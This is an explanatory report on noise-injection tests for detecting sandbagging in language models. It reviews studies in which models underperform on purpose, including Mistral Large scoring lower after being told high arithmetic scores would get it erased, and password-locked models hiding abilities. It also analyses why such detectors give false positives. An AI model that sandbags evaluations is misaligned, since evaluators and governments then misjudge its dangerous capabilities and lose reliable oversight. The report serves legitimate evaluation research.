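# When random noise raises the scores of language models that are hiding nothing

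## Noise tests, sandbagging and what counts as an honest model

In a noise test, an evaluator adds random numbers to a language model's internal values and then gives it the same exam again. The score usually drops. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a large rise is a sign of sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. Developers and governments use exam scores to judge whether a model has dangerous abilities, for instance in biology or hacking, so a sandbagging model could pass as safe. But some models also score higher under noise when nothing in their training or instructions tells them to hold back. How much a rise can prove therefore depends on how often this happens and why.

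### Weights, activations and noise

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. It computes the logits with its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training that stay the same from one question to the next. The intermediate numbers it computes from a particular text, layer by layer, are called activations. A program then uses the logits to choose the next token. Under greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, the program always takes the token with the highest logit, so the same model gives essentially the same answer on every run. The alternative is to draw the token at random, with better odds for higher logits. Greedy decoding suits noise experiments because any change in the answers must then come from the noise.

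To add weight noise, the evaluator draws a separate random number for each parameter, usually from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on zero, and adds it on. In the notation of Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*:

$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, $\varepsilon$ is an equally long list of standard Gaussian draws, and $\sigma$, the noise level, is the standard deviation of the noise the evaluator adds. A program generates $\varepsilon$ from a seed, so with a fixed seed, raising $\sigma$ moves the weights farther in the same direction. Tice and colleagues raised $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeated this sweep with five seeds.

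Activation noise disturbs a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In the post *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Fabien Roger added random vectors at layer 7 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and mostly varied only their size. Gaussian noise of this kind has mainly been applied to trained models. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero, is used mostly during training, as *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* (2026) points out.

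Accuracy should fall as $\sigma$ grows if a model gets most questions right, because it has more marks to lose than to gain. Suppose the logits on a multiple-choice question are 5.1 for A and 4.9 for B. Under greedy decoding, shifting each by a few hundredths changes nothing, but shifting each by half a point may well change the answer to B. The model then loses a mark if A was right and gains one if B was right. With still more noise, the errors of one layer feed into the next and the output stops making sense.

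The decline is often less gradual than this suggests. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of several models in random directions and found that benchmark scores stay nearly identical up to some distance and then collapse. This flat region, the basin, is wider in larger models, and a model with half a billion parameters showed only a smooth decline. Inside the basin, a model's wording often changes while its final answer stays correct, even under greedy decoding. For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, they found with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions stay in the basin at $\sigma = 0.01$. Tice and colleagues, working with other models and multiple-choice exams, saw scores typically drop to zero beyond that same level. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the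 models had presumably stopped giving usable answers. A noise level that is harmless for one model and test can evidently make scores collapse for another, which is a good reason to test a range of levels.

### Sandbagging and the two premises of the test

The word sandbagging comes from competitive sport, where it means playing below one's real level to gain an advantage later. Tice and colleagues define it, for AI, as strategic underperformance in an evaluation. "Underperformance" means that the system shows meaningfully less ability than it has, and "strategic" means that either the developer or the system itself caused this deliberately.

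*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes two typical experiments. In one, the researchers instruct the model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. In the other, they give the model the goal of advancing mathematics and tell it that a score above 50% will prevent its deployment. The model then scores lower than it does without the warning, and the need to underperform appears in its written reasoning.

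An expanded version of the noise study, which Tice and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, includes a variant of the second experiment. The researchers gave the model Mistral Large questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Each question followed a developer's note saying that if the model scored above 5% in arithmetic, the developers would withhold it from deployment and erase its arithmetic knowledge. The prompt still included an instruction for the model to do its absolute best. Mistral Large scored 66.6% on 30 problems, and its reasoning on wrong answers cited the threshold. Two noised copies got all 30 right, and their reasoning did not mention the note's incentives. Even without noise, Mistral Large returned to full performance when the researchers deleted a remark in the prompt that the answers were being monitored.

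Tice and colleagues rely on two premises to treat such gains as evidence of sandbagging. The first is that noise should never substantially improve a model that is showing its true capabilities, "barring exceedingly rare edge cases". The second is that noise will sometimes disrupt sandbagging while leaving the model's other capabilities partly intact, so that the score goes up.

Noise tests for sandbagging assume that noise will disrupt the sandbagging before it disrupts the ability being hidden. To sandbag, a model has to do something on top of the task, such as picking a wrong option after working out the right one, and this extra step may break first. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small reproduction with a different model and dataset, gives the same explanation. The most common way of sandbagging there was to skip the reasoning and guess, so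 noise only had to bring the reasoning back. Tice and colleagues concede that the assumption is less reliable on harder exams, where the ability itself is easier to disrupt. Roger added activation noise to a model trained to underperform, tested it on 32 competition maths problems with greedy decoding, and found no gain. Scores that stay flat or fall as noise increases therefore don't rule out sandbagging.

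To put a number on a gain, Tice and colleagues use the improvement ratio:

$$\text{improvement ratio} = \frac{m}{b}$$

The baseline $b$ is the model's accuracy without added noise, and $m$ is its highest accuracy anywhere in the sweeps. A model that goes from 40% to 60% has a ratio $m/b$ of 1.5. The ratio cannot fall below 1, because the sweep includes $\sigma = 0$. Since $m$ is the best of about 500 noisy scores (100 noise levels times five seeds), luck can only raise the ratio.

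A large ratio can reflect a low baseline as much as a large recovery. A gain of ten percentage points gives a ratio of 1.5 when the baseline is 20%, but 1.125 when it is 80%. The largest ratio in the 2024 study, 10.3, came from Phi-3-medium on a set of school science questions, under a prompt telling it to get the vast majority wrong. Tice and colleagues attribute this to how well the model obeyed the prompt, which left it with a comparatively low baseline.

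They also argue that the gains of sandbagging models are distinctive enough to serve as "standalone signals", without an honest model for comparison. That would be a big advantage, since an evaluator with a suspect model rarely has an honest version of it. It would also make the test depend entirely on the premise about models with nothing to hide.

### What a low score can mean

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines three terms. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it couldn't include a French–English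 dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from an evaluator who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

With these terms a low score has three possible readings:

- The ability is absent, and no reasonable prompt would bring it out.
- The model possesses the ability but the test has failed to draw it out, because of the prompt, the answer format, the decoding or a side effect of training. This is under-elicitation.
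- The model possesses the ability and withholds it, by its own strategy or its developer's design. This is sandbagging.

Under-elicitation is common enough that evaluators have to expect it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. *The Elicitation Game* refers to many cases of people eliciting latent capabilities from models, sometimes long after release. The absence of a capability is the hardest of the three to establish, since there may always be a better prompt that nobody has tried.

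Read literally, the premise that noise shouldn't improve a model "exhibiting its true capabilities" covers only models that are already scoring as high as they can. An under-elicited model is scoring below its ability, so a gain from noise would not contradict the premise. If the premise holds, a gain supports the conclusion that the model was scoring below its ability. Concluding that it was sandbagging also requires ruling out under-elicitation, which the improvement ratio alone can't do.

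In this report, a model is honest on a given test if it has no policy, learned or instructed, of scoring below its ability on that test. An honest model may still score below its ability because of a badly worded prompt or a strict grader. We define honesty per test because a model can sandbag on hacking exercises and do its best on everything else.

### Detecting sandbagging and removing it

Elicitation is any method meant to bring out a model's full ability, such as better prompts, fine-tuning (a short round of further training) or noise. Detection means deciding whether a particular model is sandbagging. A rise in score can be useful for elicitation but misleading for detection, because the score of a model that isn't sandbagging can rise too.

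In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic, Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team try to identify the sandbaggers. To win, the investigators had to assign at least 90% credence to sandbagging for each sandbagger and no more than 50% for each honest model. In the first phase, when they weren't allowed to train the models, they assigned over 90% to all three honest models. They said they were confident that only one model, Cedar, was fit to deploy, but it was a sandbagger.

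In the second phase they could fine-tune each model on a single worked example. Cedar's scores jumped, and they correctly identified it as sandbagging. But Baobab, an honest model, also improved, by ten percentage points on a set of hard science questions, and they continued to suspect it. An evaluator who only wants each model's best score can count such a gain as a success, whether the method removed sandbagging or fixed a bad prompt. A sandbagging detector has to distinguish between these causes, and every honest model that gains is a potential false positive.

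The rarer sandbagging is, the larger the share of flagged models that are false positives. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 sandbag, and a test catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag about 59 models, about 50 of them honest.

Noise has one advantage over fine-tuning as a test for sandbagging, since fine-tuning can teach a model the skill being tested. In the auditing game, fine-tuning on a single demonstration took most models to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and copying the moves was enough to win. Random noise contains no information about the task, so a large gain from a typical noise draw suggests that the model already had the ability. This argument is weaker for the best of hundreds of draws, since choosing a draw by its score uses information about the correct answers.

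### Password-locked models and matched controls

To measure how often a detector is wrong, researchers need models that they already know to be hiding ability or not. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models, called password-locked models, by training them to reproduce a much weaker model's answers to ordinary prompts, and strong answers when the same kind of prompt includes a password. In their coding experiments, a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters learned to write code as badly as Pythia-1B, a model about a seventh of its size, unless the password was present.

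A higher score with the password shows that the model still has the ability. A low score alone could mean that the model lost the skill in fine-tuning, but a string of meaningless characters can't restore a lost skill. Taylor and colleagues therefore required each of their sandbagging models to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, and they ruled out passwords that helped to solve the task. For one model, Oak, the password was two-space indentation in its tool descriptions, which gives no information about hacking. Oak did its best on hacking challenges with that indentation and underperformed with the usual four spaces.

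The unlocked version is a useful control for noise tests. It has the same weights as the locked version, and an evaluator can use the same test, grader and noise for both, so only the password differs. By construction, the unlocked version isn't holding back, so sandbagging can't explain a rise in its score.

Experiments that use prompts to induce sandbagging don't match their controls as closely. In the 2024 study, the honest prompt was short, while the sandbagging prompt for the Phi-3 models was long and appealed to the future of humanity. Tice and colleagues checked whether prompt length mattered by running Llama-3-8B-Instruct with prompts that differed only in the maximum percentage of answers it should get right. Noise still raised the score by more than 10% whenever that maximum was below 70%, so length doesn't explain the gains. A long instruction to fail might still affect a model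 in ways that have little to do with withholding.

Unlocked models aren't perfect controls either. Locking can do damage that the password doesn't undo. On one group of reasoning tasks, Oak scored 8% below the model it came from, whether locked or unlocked. An unlocked model may therefore be somewhat under-elicited, but it is still honest, and a detector that flags it is wrong. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning. This limits what locked models can show about real sandbagging, but matters much less for unlocked ones.

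Results on honest models conflict. Tice and colleagues saw no gain from noise in their unlocked models, while Taylor and colleagues saw gains in theirs. Gan and Isola report that many small random changes to a large pretrained model's weights improve its performance on a given task. So when does noise raise an honest model's scores, and by how much?

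## The honest control models in the first noise-injection study

In 2025, Tice and colleagues measured how noise affects both honest and sandbagging models, which gave an early result for honest ones. The models ranged from about seven billion parameters to about 120 billion, the size of Mistral Large. Some sandbagged because a prompt told them to, and others because of fine-tuning. The exams were GSM8K and three multiple-choice sets: MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects; a set of school science questions from the research institute AI2; and WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or hack computers. Some were "tiny" benchmarks, cut down from the full exams.

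The study ran honest and sandbagging models through the same noise sweep. Each of the 24 rows in the main results table gives an honest model's best score with noise divided by its score without noise. This ratio is exactly 1.000 in four rows, where no amount of noise beat the baseline, and above 1.000 in the other 20. The highest, 1.143, came from Llama-3-8B on GSM8K and is equivalent to going from 70 to 80 correct answers out of 100. The sandbagging versions had ratios from about 1.2 to 10.3.

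So most of the honest models scored higher at some noise level than without noise. This is compatible with the summary by Tice and colleagues, in which models that aren't sandbagging show "predictable performance degradation with increasing noise", because the summary describes the trend of the scores and the ratio uses only the highest one.

### Why the best of many noisy scores beats the baseline

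Weight noise changes some of a model's answers, mostly on questions where the model was close to undecided. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, the small reproduction mentioned earlier, includes a question of this kind. Jasper buys two pounds of cheddar for $10, cream cheese at "half the price of the cheddar", and cold cuts at twice the price. He spends $22.50 if "the price" means the price per pound, or $35 if it means what he paid for the cheddar. The reproduction's honest model used the first reading and its sandbagging model used the second. Noise could plausibly switch a model from one reading to the other, and whether the model gains or loses a mark depends on which reading the answer key uses.

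Now suppose that each noised copy of the model turns four wrong answers into right ones and four right answers into wrong ones, on average. The noise has then added no ability, and the average score is still 65. But the numbers vary from copy to copy. One copy might gain seven marks and lose two, and another might gain three and lose six. If gains and losses are independent and each follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of scattered events), each has a variance of 4, so the net change has a standard deviation of

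$$s = \sqrt{4 + 4} \approx 2.8 \text{ points}$$

An evaluator who tests a single noised copy will therefore usually see a score within about three points of 65. An evaluator who tests many copies and reports the best one will see a higher score. On average, the largest of $n$ independent draws from a bell curve lies $c_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $c_n$ is a known number that grows slowly with $n$. For 50 draws it is about 2.25. The expected improvement ratio is then

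$$\frac{b + c_n s}{b} = \frac{65 + 2.25 \times 2.83}{65} \approx \frac{71.4}{65} \approx 1.10$$

The best of 50 copies gains about 6.4 points, although none of them is better at the task than the original. This selection effect influences every ratio in the study, for both honest and sandbagging models.

The size of the effect depends on how many of the draws are independent. Many of the 500 scores from the five seeds are near-duplicates. With a fixed seed, the noise at $\sigma = 0.0050$ and at $\sigma = 0.0051$ moves the weights in the same direction by almost the same distance, so the two copies will give mostly the same answers. The lowest noise levels change hardly any answers, and at the highest levels many models have collapsed. The effective number of draws is between five and 500, and 50 is only a guess.

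| Independent draws | Average gain of the best copy | Ratio with a baseline of 65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.3 points | 1.05 |
| 50 | 6.4 points | 1.10 |
| 100 | 7.1 points | 1.11 |
| 500 | 8.6 points | 1.13 |

The guess doesn't matter very much, because going from five draws to 500 raises the expected ratio only from 1.05 to 1.13. Luck could produce most of the honest models' range in the study, which runs from 1.000 to 1.143.

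In this example, the four ratios of exactly 1.000 need more explaining than the 20 above it. If noise neither helped nor hurt on average, a single noised copy would beat the baseline about 43% of the time and tie with it about 14% of the time. With only five independent copies, at least one would beat the baseline in 94% of sweeps, so nearly all 24 honest ratios should be above 1.000. In the four exceptions, noise may have lowered the scores from the start, or the models may have had few wrong answers left to correct.

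The example assumes that noise leaves the average score unchanged, which is roughly right for small amounts of noise. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) measured the accuracy of several models while adding noise to their hidden states (the activations passed between layers). As the noise increased, accuracy was relatively stable at first, then fell steeply and levelled off near random guessing. With noise a fifth as large as the hidden state, accuracy was still within 2–5% of the undisturbed score. Chen and colleagues found a similar flat region for changes to the weights.

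A small average loss doesn't remove the selection effect either. If noise lowers the model's score by three points on average, the best of 50 noisy copies still scores about 3.4 points above the original, a ratio of 1.05. So an honest model can get worse under noise, as Tice and colleagues describe, and still have a ratio above 1.

More seeds would raise the honest ratios a little further, but they would also help to catch sandbaggers. In the reproduction, noise recovered the hidden ability only for some seeds. If one seed in ten disrupts a model's sandbagging, a test with five seeds has a 41% chance of including such a seed, and a test with 100 seeds is almost certain to. Going from five seeds to 100 also raises the lucky gain of the honest model in the table from 3.3 points to 7.1. The larger test still seems worthwhile, provided the evaluator raises the threshold for suspicion, because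 a threshold chosen for five seeds would flag more honest models when applied to 100.

The evaluator can remove the effect of lucky selection by retesting the best of the 50 copies on 100 new questions. The copy's score should fall back to about 65, because its 71 came from chance. A copy that had recovered a hidden ability would keep most of its gain.

### Short tests and long answers

The lucky gain shrinks as the test gets longer. If noise flips the same proportion of answers on a test of 1,000 questions, the standard deviation falls from 2.8 points to 0.9. The best of 50 copies then gains about two points, and the ratio is 1.03 instead of 1.10. Shortened benchmarks save a lot of computing when an evaluator has to run the same test 500 times, but they make the maximum less reliable. On 30 questions, the same calculation gives a lucky gain of nearly 12 points, still far less than the 33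 points Mistral Large gained on its 30 maths problems.

The number of answers that noise changes also matters, and it probably differs between exams. To change a multiple-choice answer, noise has to push one option's logit above another's. A GSM8K solution is several lines long, and a different token early on can change the rest of the calculation. This may be why the highest honest ratio came from GSM8K. If noise flipped eight answers each way instead of four, the standard deviation would be 4 points and the best of 50 copies would gain 9 points, for a ratio of 1.14.

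That is very close to Llama-3-8B's 1.143, but the match partly reflects the choice of numbers. It shows only that luck could produce a ratio of this size. Noise may also have made Llama-3-8B slightly better at these problems, for instance by making it lay out its working more carefully, and that could produce the same ratio.

The baseline also depends partly on luck. In theory, a model at temperature 0 gives the same answers every time, but in the reproduction they sometimes varied. A possible cause is that graphics processors round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of operations. If the single baseline run comes out a point low, every noised score looks a point better. When Taylor and colleagues later used the improvement ratio, they averaged the baseline over several seeds. This makes the denominator less variable but doesn't remove the selection effect from the numerator.

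### How a low baseline inflates the ratio

A low baseline inflates the ratio whether the gain is real or lucky. The 6.4-point gain in the example gives a ratio of 1.10 from a baseline of 65, but 1.26 from 25 and 1.64 from 10. An honest model that doesn't know the answers and guesses on four-option questions could therefore reach 1.26 by chance, while the lowest sandbagging ratios in the study were about 1.2.

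This matters because evaluators most want to test for sandbagging on exams of dangerous knowledge, which can be hard. An honest model that does badly on such an exam has the same low baseline as a sandbagger, and luck inflates its ratio in the same way. Honest models that do well are the safest from suspicion because no score can exceed 100%, so a model with a baseline of 85% can't have a ratio above 1.18.

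Part of the gap between the honest and sandbagging ratios would therefore exist even if noise had no effect on the sandbagging. Suppose a model scores 80 when honest and 30 when told to underperform. If luck adds 6.4 points to each score, the ratios are 1.08 and 1.21. An evaluator comparing these ratios could wrongly conclude that noise had disrupted the sandbagging.

Luck doesn't plausibly explain the highest ratios. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.3 requires a baseline below 10%, and a lucky gain of six or seven points on a baseline just under 10% would give a ratio below 2. Unless the baseline was close to zero, the noise must have restored correct answers on a large part of the exam. For ratios like this, the points gained are more informative than the ratio, and an evaluator should report both.

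### The classifier and its false positives

Tice and colleagues built a classifier that uses the ratios and curves from a model's response to noise to label the model as sandbagging or honest. It was right 96.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a linear classifier.

Accuracy combines two kinds of error with very different consequences: missing a sandbagger and flagging an honest model. If half the test cases were honest models, the 3.8% error rate would be compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from zero to 7.6%. It would be zero if every error was a missed sandbagger, and 7.6% if every error was a wrongly flagged honest model. Where sandbagging is rare, an evaluator could accept a classifier with no false positives, but most of the models flagged at a 7.6% false-positive rate would be honest.

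Tice and colleagues say they expect false positives for Llama-8B on GSM8K, which produced the ratio of 1.143, the largest gain from noise by an honest model in their study. This would make sense if their classifier relies on gains under noise, because a gain from luck or from a small real improvement looks like a weak case of sandbagging.

It would be useful to know the classifier's accuracy on honest models with low baselines, where the selection effect is largest. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because a classifier could be right about every honest model that scores 80%, wrong about most that score 25%, and still have high overall accuracy if the test set contained few low-scoring honest models.

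### Can the signal stand without an honest baseline?

Tice and colleagues claim that an evaluator doesn't need an honest model for comparison, and the numbers give this some support. The highest honest ratio is 1.143 and the lowest sandbagging ratio is about 1.2, so a cutoff between the two would have sorted every row correctly.

But finding that cutoff requires both models known to be honest and models known to be sandbagging, and the cutoff might not apply to another exam. A ratio of 1.15 would be far beyond luck with 1,000 questions and a baseline of 65, while a ratio of 1.25 would be unremarkable with 100 questions and a baseline of 25. An evaluator who used 1.17 as a universal threshold would miss real gains in the first case and flag an honest model in the second.

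An evaluator can correct for this without an honest version of the model, by looking at which answers changed. Let $G$ be the number of wrong answers that became right in a noised copy and $L$ the number of right answers that became wrong. If the changes were random with no average effect, then

$$z = \frac{G - L}{\sqrt{G + L}}$$

would behave roughly like a draw from a standard bell curve. (This is the idea behind McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two sets of answers to the same questions.) A copy with $G = 30$ and $L = 5$ has $z \approx 4.2$. Even the best of 500 independent copies would average only about 3 by luck, so a value of 4.2 suggests a real gain. This calculation uses the suspect model's own answers and takes account of the length of the test, the baseline and how many answers the noise disturbs.

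The claim still holds for large gains despite the selection effect. If a model goes from 20% to 60% on a test of 100 questions, luck can't explain the gain, and the evaluator doesn't need an honest model to see that. Inferring sandbagging from the gain still depends on the assumption that noise almost never makes an honest model substantially better. Tice and colleagues' evidence for this assumption is that none of the 24 ratios from honest models was above 1.143.

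Twenty-four rows is a small sample. If 12% of honest models had ratios above 1.2, an evaluator who tested 24 of them would have about a 5% chance of finding none. The real uncertainty is larger, because the rows come from a handful of models tested on a few exams, so they aren't independent. The exams are also among the most widely used in the field, and researchers have had plenty of time to find prompts and answer formats that work well on them. An honest model facing a new exam with an untried prompt is more likely to be under-elicited, which leaves more room for noise to raise its score.

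Two later studies also suggest that the assumption is too strong. Using RandOpt, a method based on random weight changes, Gan and Isola raised the GSM8K score of an ordinary model with half a billion parameters from 39.9% to 61.2%, and they argue that sandbagging doesn't explain the gain. That ratio, 1.53, would fall within the range of the sandbagging models here, although RandOpt does more than pick a single lucky noise draw. Taylor and colleagues found ratios of about 2 in models prompted to sandbag, in line with the first study, but their unlocked models often improved too.

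The claim that the signal needs no honest baseline therefore holds for establishing that a large gain is real, but not for concluding that the model was sandbagging.

### A replication on a smaller model

The reproduction, a final project for the AI safety research course ARENA, gives the most detailed look at what changes under noise. Its author tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the first 350 questions of GSM8K, made noised copies using ten seeds and five noise levels, and ran every copy with both an honest prompt and a sandbagging prompt.

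The honest prompt called the model a talented mathematician. The sandbagging prompt told it to underperform and to be much less capable at maths than normal. Both asked for step-by-step reasoning, with the final answer after the word "ANSWER:". The prompts aren't a perfect match, since only the honest one included the compliment, but the weights, questions and noise were the same for both.

With the sandbagging prompt, accuracy rose for some seeds. Sometimes a little noise lowered the score further, and more of the same noise then raised it. An evaluator who stopped at the first drop would have missed the gain, which is a good reason to test many noise levels despite the selection effect.

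The author then checked how often each copy skipped the reasoning and began its response with "ANSWER:". With the sandbagging prompt, this rate was strongly correlated with accuracy, which led the author to identify guessing as the main strategy. With the honest prompt, the model rarely skipped the reasoning at any noise level.

Unlike the improvement ratio, that check identifies a specific behaviour that lowered the score and shows that scores were higher when that behaviour disappeared. The honest model had no such behaviour for noise to remove. The post shows the honest model's scores in a chart without reporting an improvement ratio, so they can't be compared directly with the ratios of 1.000 to 1.143 in the larger study. Luck should play a smaller part here, though. With 350 questions and the same proportion of flipped answers as in the example above, the best of 50 independent copies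 would gain only about 3.4 points.

Some of the sandbagging was harder to see. In one problem, a sea monster eats a ship every hundred years for three hundred years, and each ship carries twice as many people as the last. The sandbagging model reasoned through the problem but had the monster rise every year, so it added up 300 ships instead of three. An honest small model could easily make the same mistake. If noise corrected it, the evaluator would see one more right answer but couldn't tell whether the error had been deliberate.

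The replication also suggests why sandbagging models can gain so much more than honest ones. In the worked example, noise flips answers one at a time, and the gains and losses mostly cancel. But when a model skips its reasoning on hundreds of questions, a single change in behaviour can recover marks on many of them at once. An honest model could gain as much if some habit was lowering its score across the whole test. For example, it might answer without reasoning because the prompt asked for a short reply, and noise that made its replies longer could raise its score in the same way.

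## The UK AI Security Institute's test with matched honest versions

In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues published a noise test in which each sandbagging model had an honest version with identical weights. In the auditing game described earlier, the blinded investigators had classified one of the five models correctly before they could train the models, and two afterwards. The investigators had never tried noise, so Taylor and colleagues ran the later test to find out whether it could have helped.

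Both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, are password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar underperforms on most tasks without its password, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The game used five tests: BIG-Bench Hard (multi-step reasoning), BigCodeBench (programming), Intercode CTF (hacking challenges in which the model has to find a hidden string), GPQA Diamond (very hard multiple-choice science questions) and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. Without noise, the models scored as follows, in percent:

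| Test | Cedar locked | Cedar unlocked | Oak locked | Oak unlocked | Original Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 75 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 89 |
| BigCodeBench | 44 | 48 | 53 | 54 | 48 |
| Intercode CTF | 31 | 58 | 28 | 41 | 56 |
| GPQA Diamond | 37 | 45 | 49 | 51 | 49 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 59 | 96 | 37 | 39 | 100 |

Sandbagging is the gap between a model's locked and unlocked scores, while any gap between its unlocked score and the original model's is accidental damage from the fine-tuning. Unlocked Cedar never scores more than four points below the original, but unlocked Oak scores 15 points below it on the hacking challenges and 61 points below it at tic-tac-toe.

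### Low-rank noise

Tice and colleagues drew a separate random number for every weight. Taylor and colleagues used LoRA adapters instead, which are normally a tool for cheap fine-tuning. A model stores most of its weights in large matrices, and an adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a large one:

$$W' = W + \sigma B A$$

If $W$ has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, $B$ might have 8,000 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ might have 16 rows and 8,000 columns. In fine-tuning, a program adjusts $B$ and $A$ until the model does better. In the noise test, $B$ and $A$ are random, and the evaluator varies only $\sigma$. The product $BA$ changes all 64 million entries of $W$, but it comes from only 256,000 random numbers, so the changes to different weights are related. The noise is called "low-rank" because the term it adds to the matrix's output depends on only 16 numbers computed from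 the input.

Before using this low-rank noise on Cedar and Oak, the researchers tested it on models prompted to sandbag. The improvement ratio was typically about 2, which replicated the first study. The noise can therefore disrupt sandbagging, at least when a prompt causes it.

They then raised $\sigma$ step by step, using several seeds, for the locked and unlocked versions of Cedar and Oak, and plotted the original Llama's ratios for comparison. They didn't test the game's three honest models, so the unlocked versions and the original Llama are the only honest cases.

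The test took a lot of computation. The hacking set has 78 challenges, each of which can take many steps, and a sweep as large as the one in the first study would require 39,000 attempts. In an informal commentary on the study, Taylor and Bloom describe the method as "surprisingly computationally intensive".

### What the average ratios cover

Taylor and colleagues report an average improvement ratio of 1.094 ± 0.116 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 ± 0.076 on tasks where they performed well. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018), meaning a gap this large would be unusual if noise affected both groups of tasks equally. But scores usually rose somewhat in both groups.

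The best single results were much higher than the average. Locked Cedar reached a ratio of up to 1.25 on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond, about as much as the password restores on those tests. Unlocked Cedar's scores also rose on them, though often slightly less. Across all the tests, noise recovered only a small part of what the models were hiding. If it had restored Cedar's unlocked scores on all five tests and Oak's on the hacking challenges, the average ratio for those six cases would have been 1.41.

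The study doesn't list the model–task pairs behind each average. The group that "performed well" could contain the unlocked versions, Oak on the tasks where it doesn't sandbag, or both. According to the main text, Oak sandbags only on the hacking challenges, but an appendix also includes tic-tac-toe. The password raises Oak's tic-tac-toe score by just two points, while noise raises it strongly. If that score went into the sandbagging average, part of the 1.094 comes from noise repairing accidental damage.

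The study doesn't define the ± either, but the p-value indicates what it probably means. In an ordinary comparison of two averages, p = 0.018 means the difference is about 2.4 times its standard error (the typical error in an estimate). The difference here is 0.056, so its standard error should be about 0.024. If 0.116 and 0.076 were standard errors, the difference would have a standard error of 0.139 and p would be around 0.7. They are almost certainly standard deviations, which measure how widely the individual cases spread around their average.

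With spreads that wide, it takes about 35 cases in each group to reach p = 0.018. Two models and a handful of tests don't provide 35 cases of sandbagging, so the researchers may have counted each random seed as a separate case. They may also have used a paired test, which needs fewer cases. Repeating a test with new seeds shows how much the result depends on the noise draw, but little about how a third model would behave. The evidence for a general difference is therefore probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

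### Why a significant difference can be a poor detector

With enough cases, even a tiny difference between two groups' averages can produce a very small p-value. But an evaluator with one suspect model has only one ratio and needs to know which group it came from. How reliably they can tell depends on how much the groups overlap, and collecting more cases doesn't reduce the overlap.

Suppose the ± are standard deviations and both groups roughly follow bell curves. Pick one sandbagging case and one honest case at random. The chance that the sandbagging case has the higher ratio is

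$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.094 - 1.038}{\sqrt{0.116^2 + 0.076^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.40) \approx 0.66$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A coin toss would get 50%, and a perfect detector 100%.

The bell curve is only an approximation, because an improvement ratio normally can't fall below 1, and these curves put a fifth of the sandbagging cases and almost a third of the honest ones there. The real distributions presumably have many cases close to 1 and a few far above it. If the gains above 1 followed exponential distributions with the same averages, the answer would be $0.094/(0.094 + 0.038)$, or about 71%, which is close enough to the bell-curve result that the conclusion about the detector stays the same.

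Under the bell-curve assumption, an evaluator who flags every ratio above a cutoff would get roughly these results:

| Cutoff | Sandbagging cases flagged | Honest cases flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05 | 65% | 44% |
| 1.10 | 48% | 21% |
| 1.15 | 31% | 7% |
| 1.20 | 18% | 2% |

In the first study, a cutoff of 1.17 would have sorted all the honest and sandbagging models correctly. In this test, the same cutoff would catch about a quarter of the sandbagging cases and flag about 4% of the honest ones.

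Some of the remaining difference may reflect the locked models' lower baselines. Adding three points to each score in the six sandbagging cases above gives an average ratio of 1.07 for the locked models and 1.05 for the unlocked ones. If the reported gap comes from those cases, this difference accounts for more than a third of it.

Luck may also explain much of the honest models' average gain, since 1.038 is well below the 1.10 that chance alone produced in the earlier example. Taylor and colleagues don't report retesting the best noised copies on new questions, so we can't tell from the average whether noise made any honest model better.

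### Noise and under-elicitation

There is better evidence that some of the gains are real. For each model and task, Taylor and colleagues compared the improvement ratio with how far the model's score without noise fell below the original Llama's. Larger drops tended to go with larger gains from noise. The correlation was 0.74, so the size of the drop accounts for about 55% of the variation in the ratios.

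The trend lines for locked and unlocked models had similar slopes. If noise specifically counteracted sandbagging, a locked model that had lost 20 points on purpose should have gained more than an unlocked one that had lost 20 points by accident. The researchers concluded that noise detects under-elicitation in general, revealing "where a model underperforms but not why".

Oak shows this most clearly. Noise significantly raised its scores on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond, where nobody had trained it to underperform, and the researchers suspect that it is under-elicited on both. Its tic-tac-toe score had fallen by over 60 points, whether or not it was given its password. If an evaluator saw that score jump under noise, they would have good reason to think that Oak could play better, but they would be wrong to conclude that it was hiding the ability behind its password.

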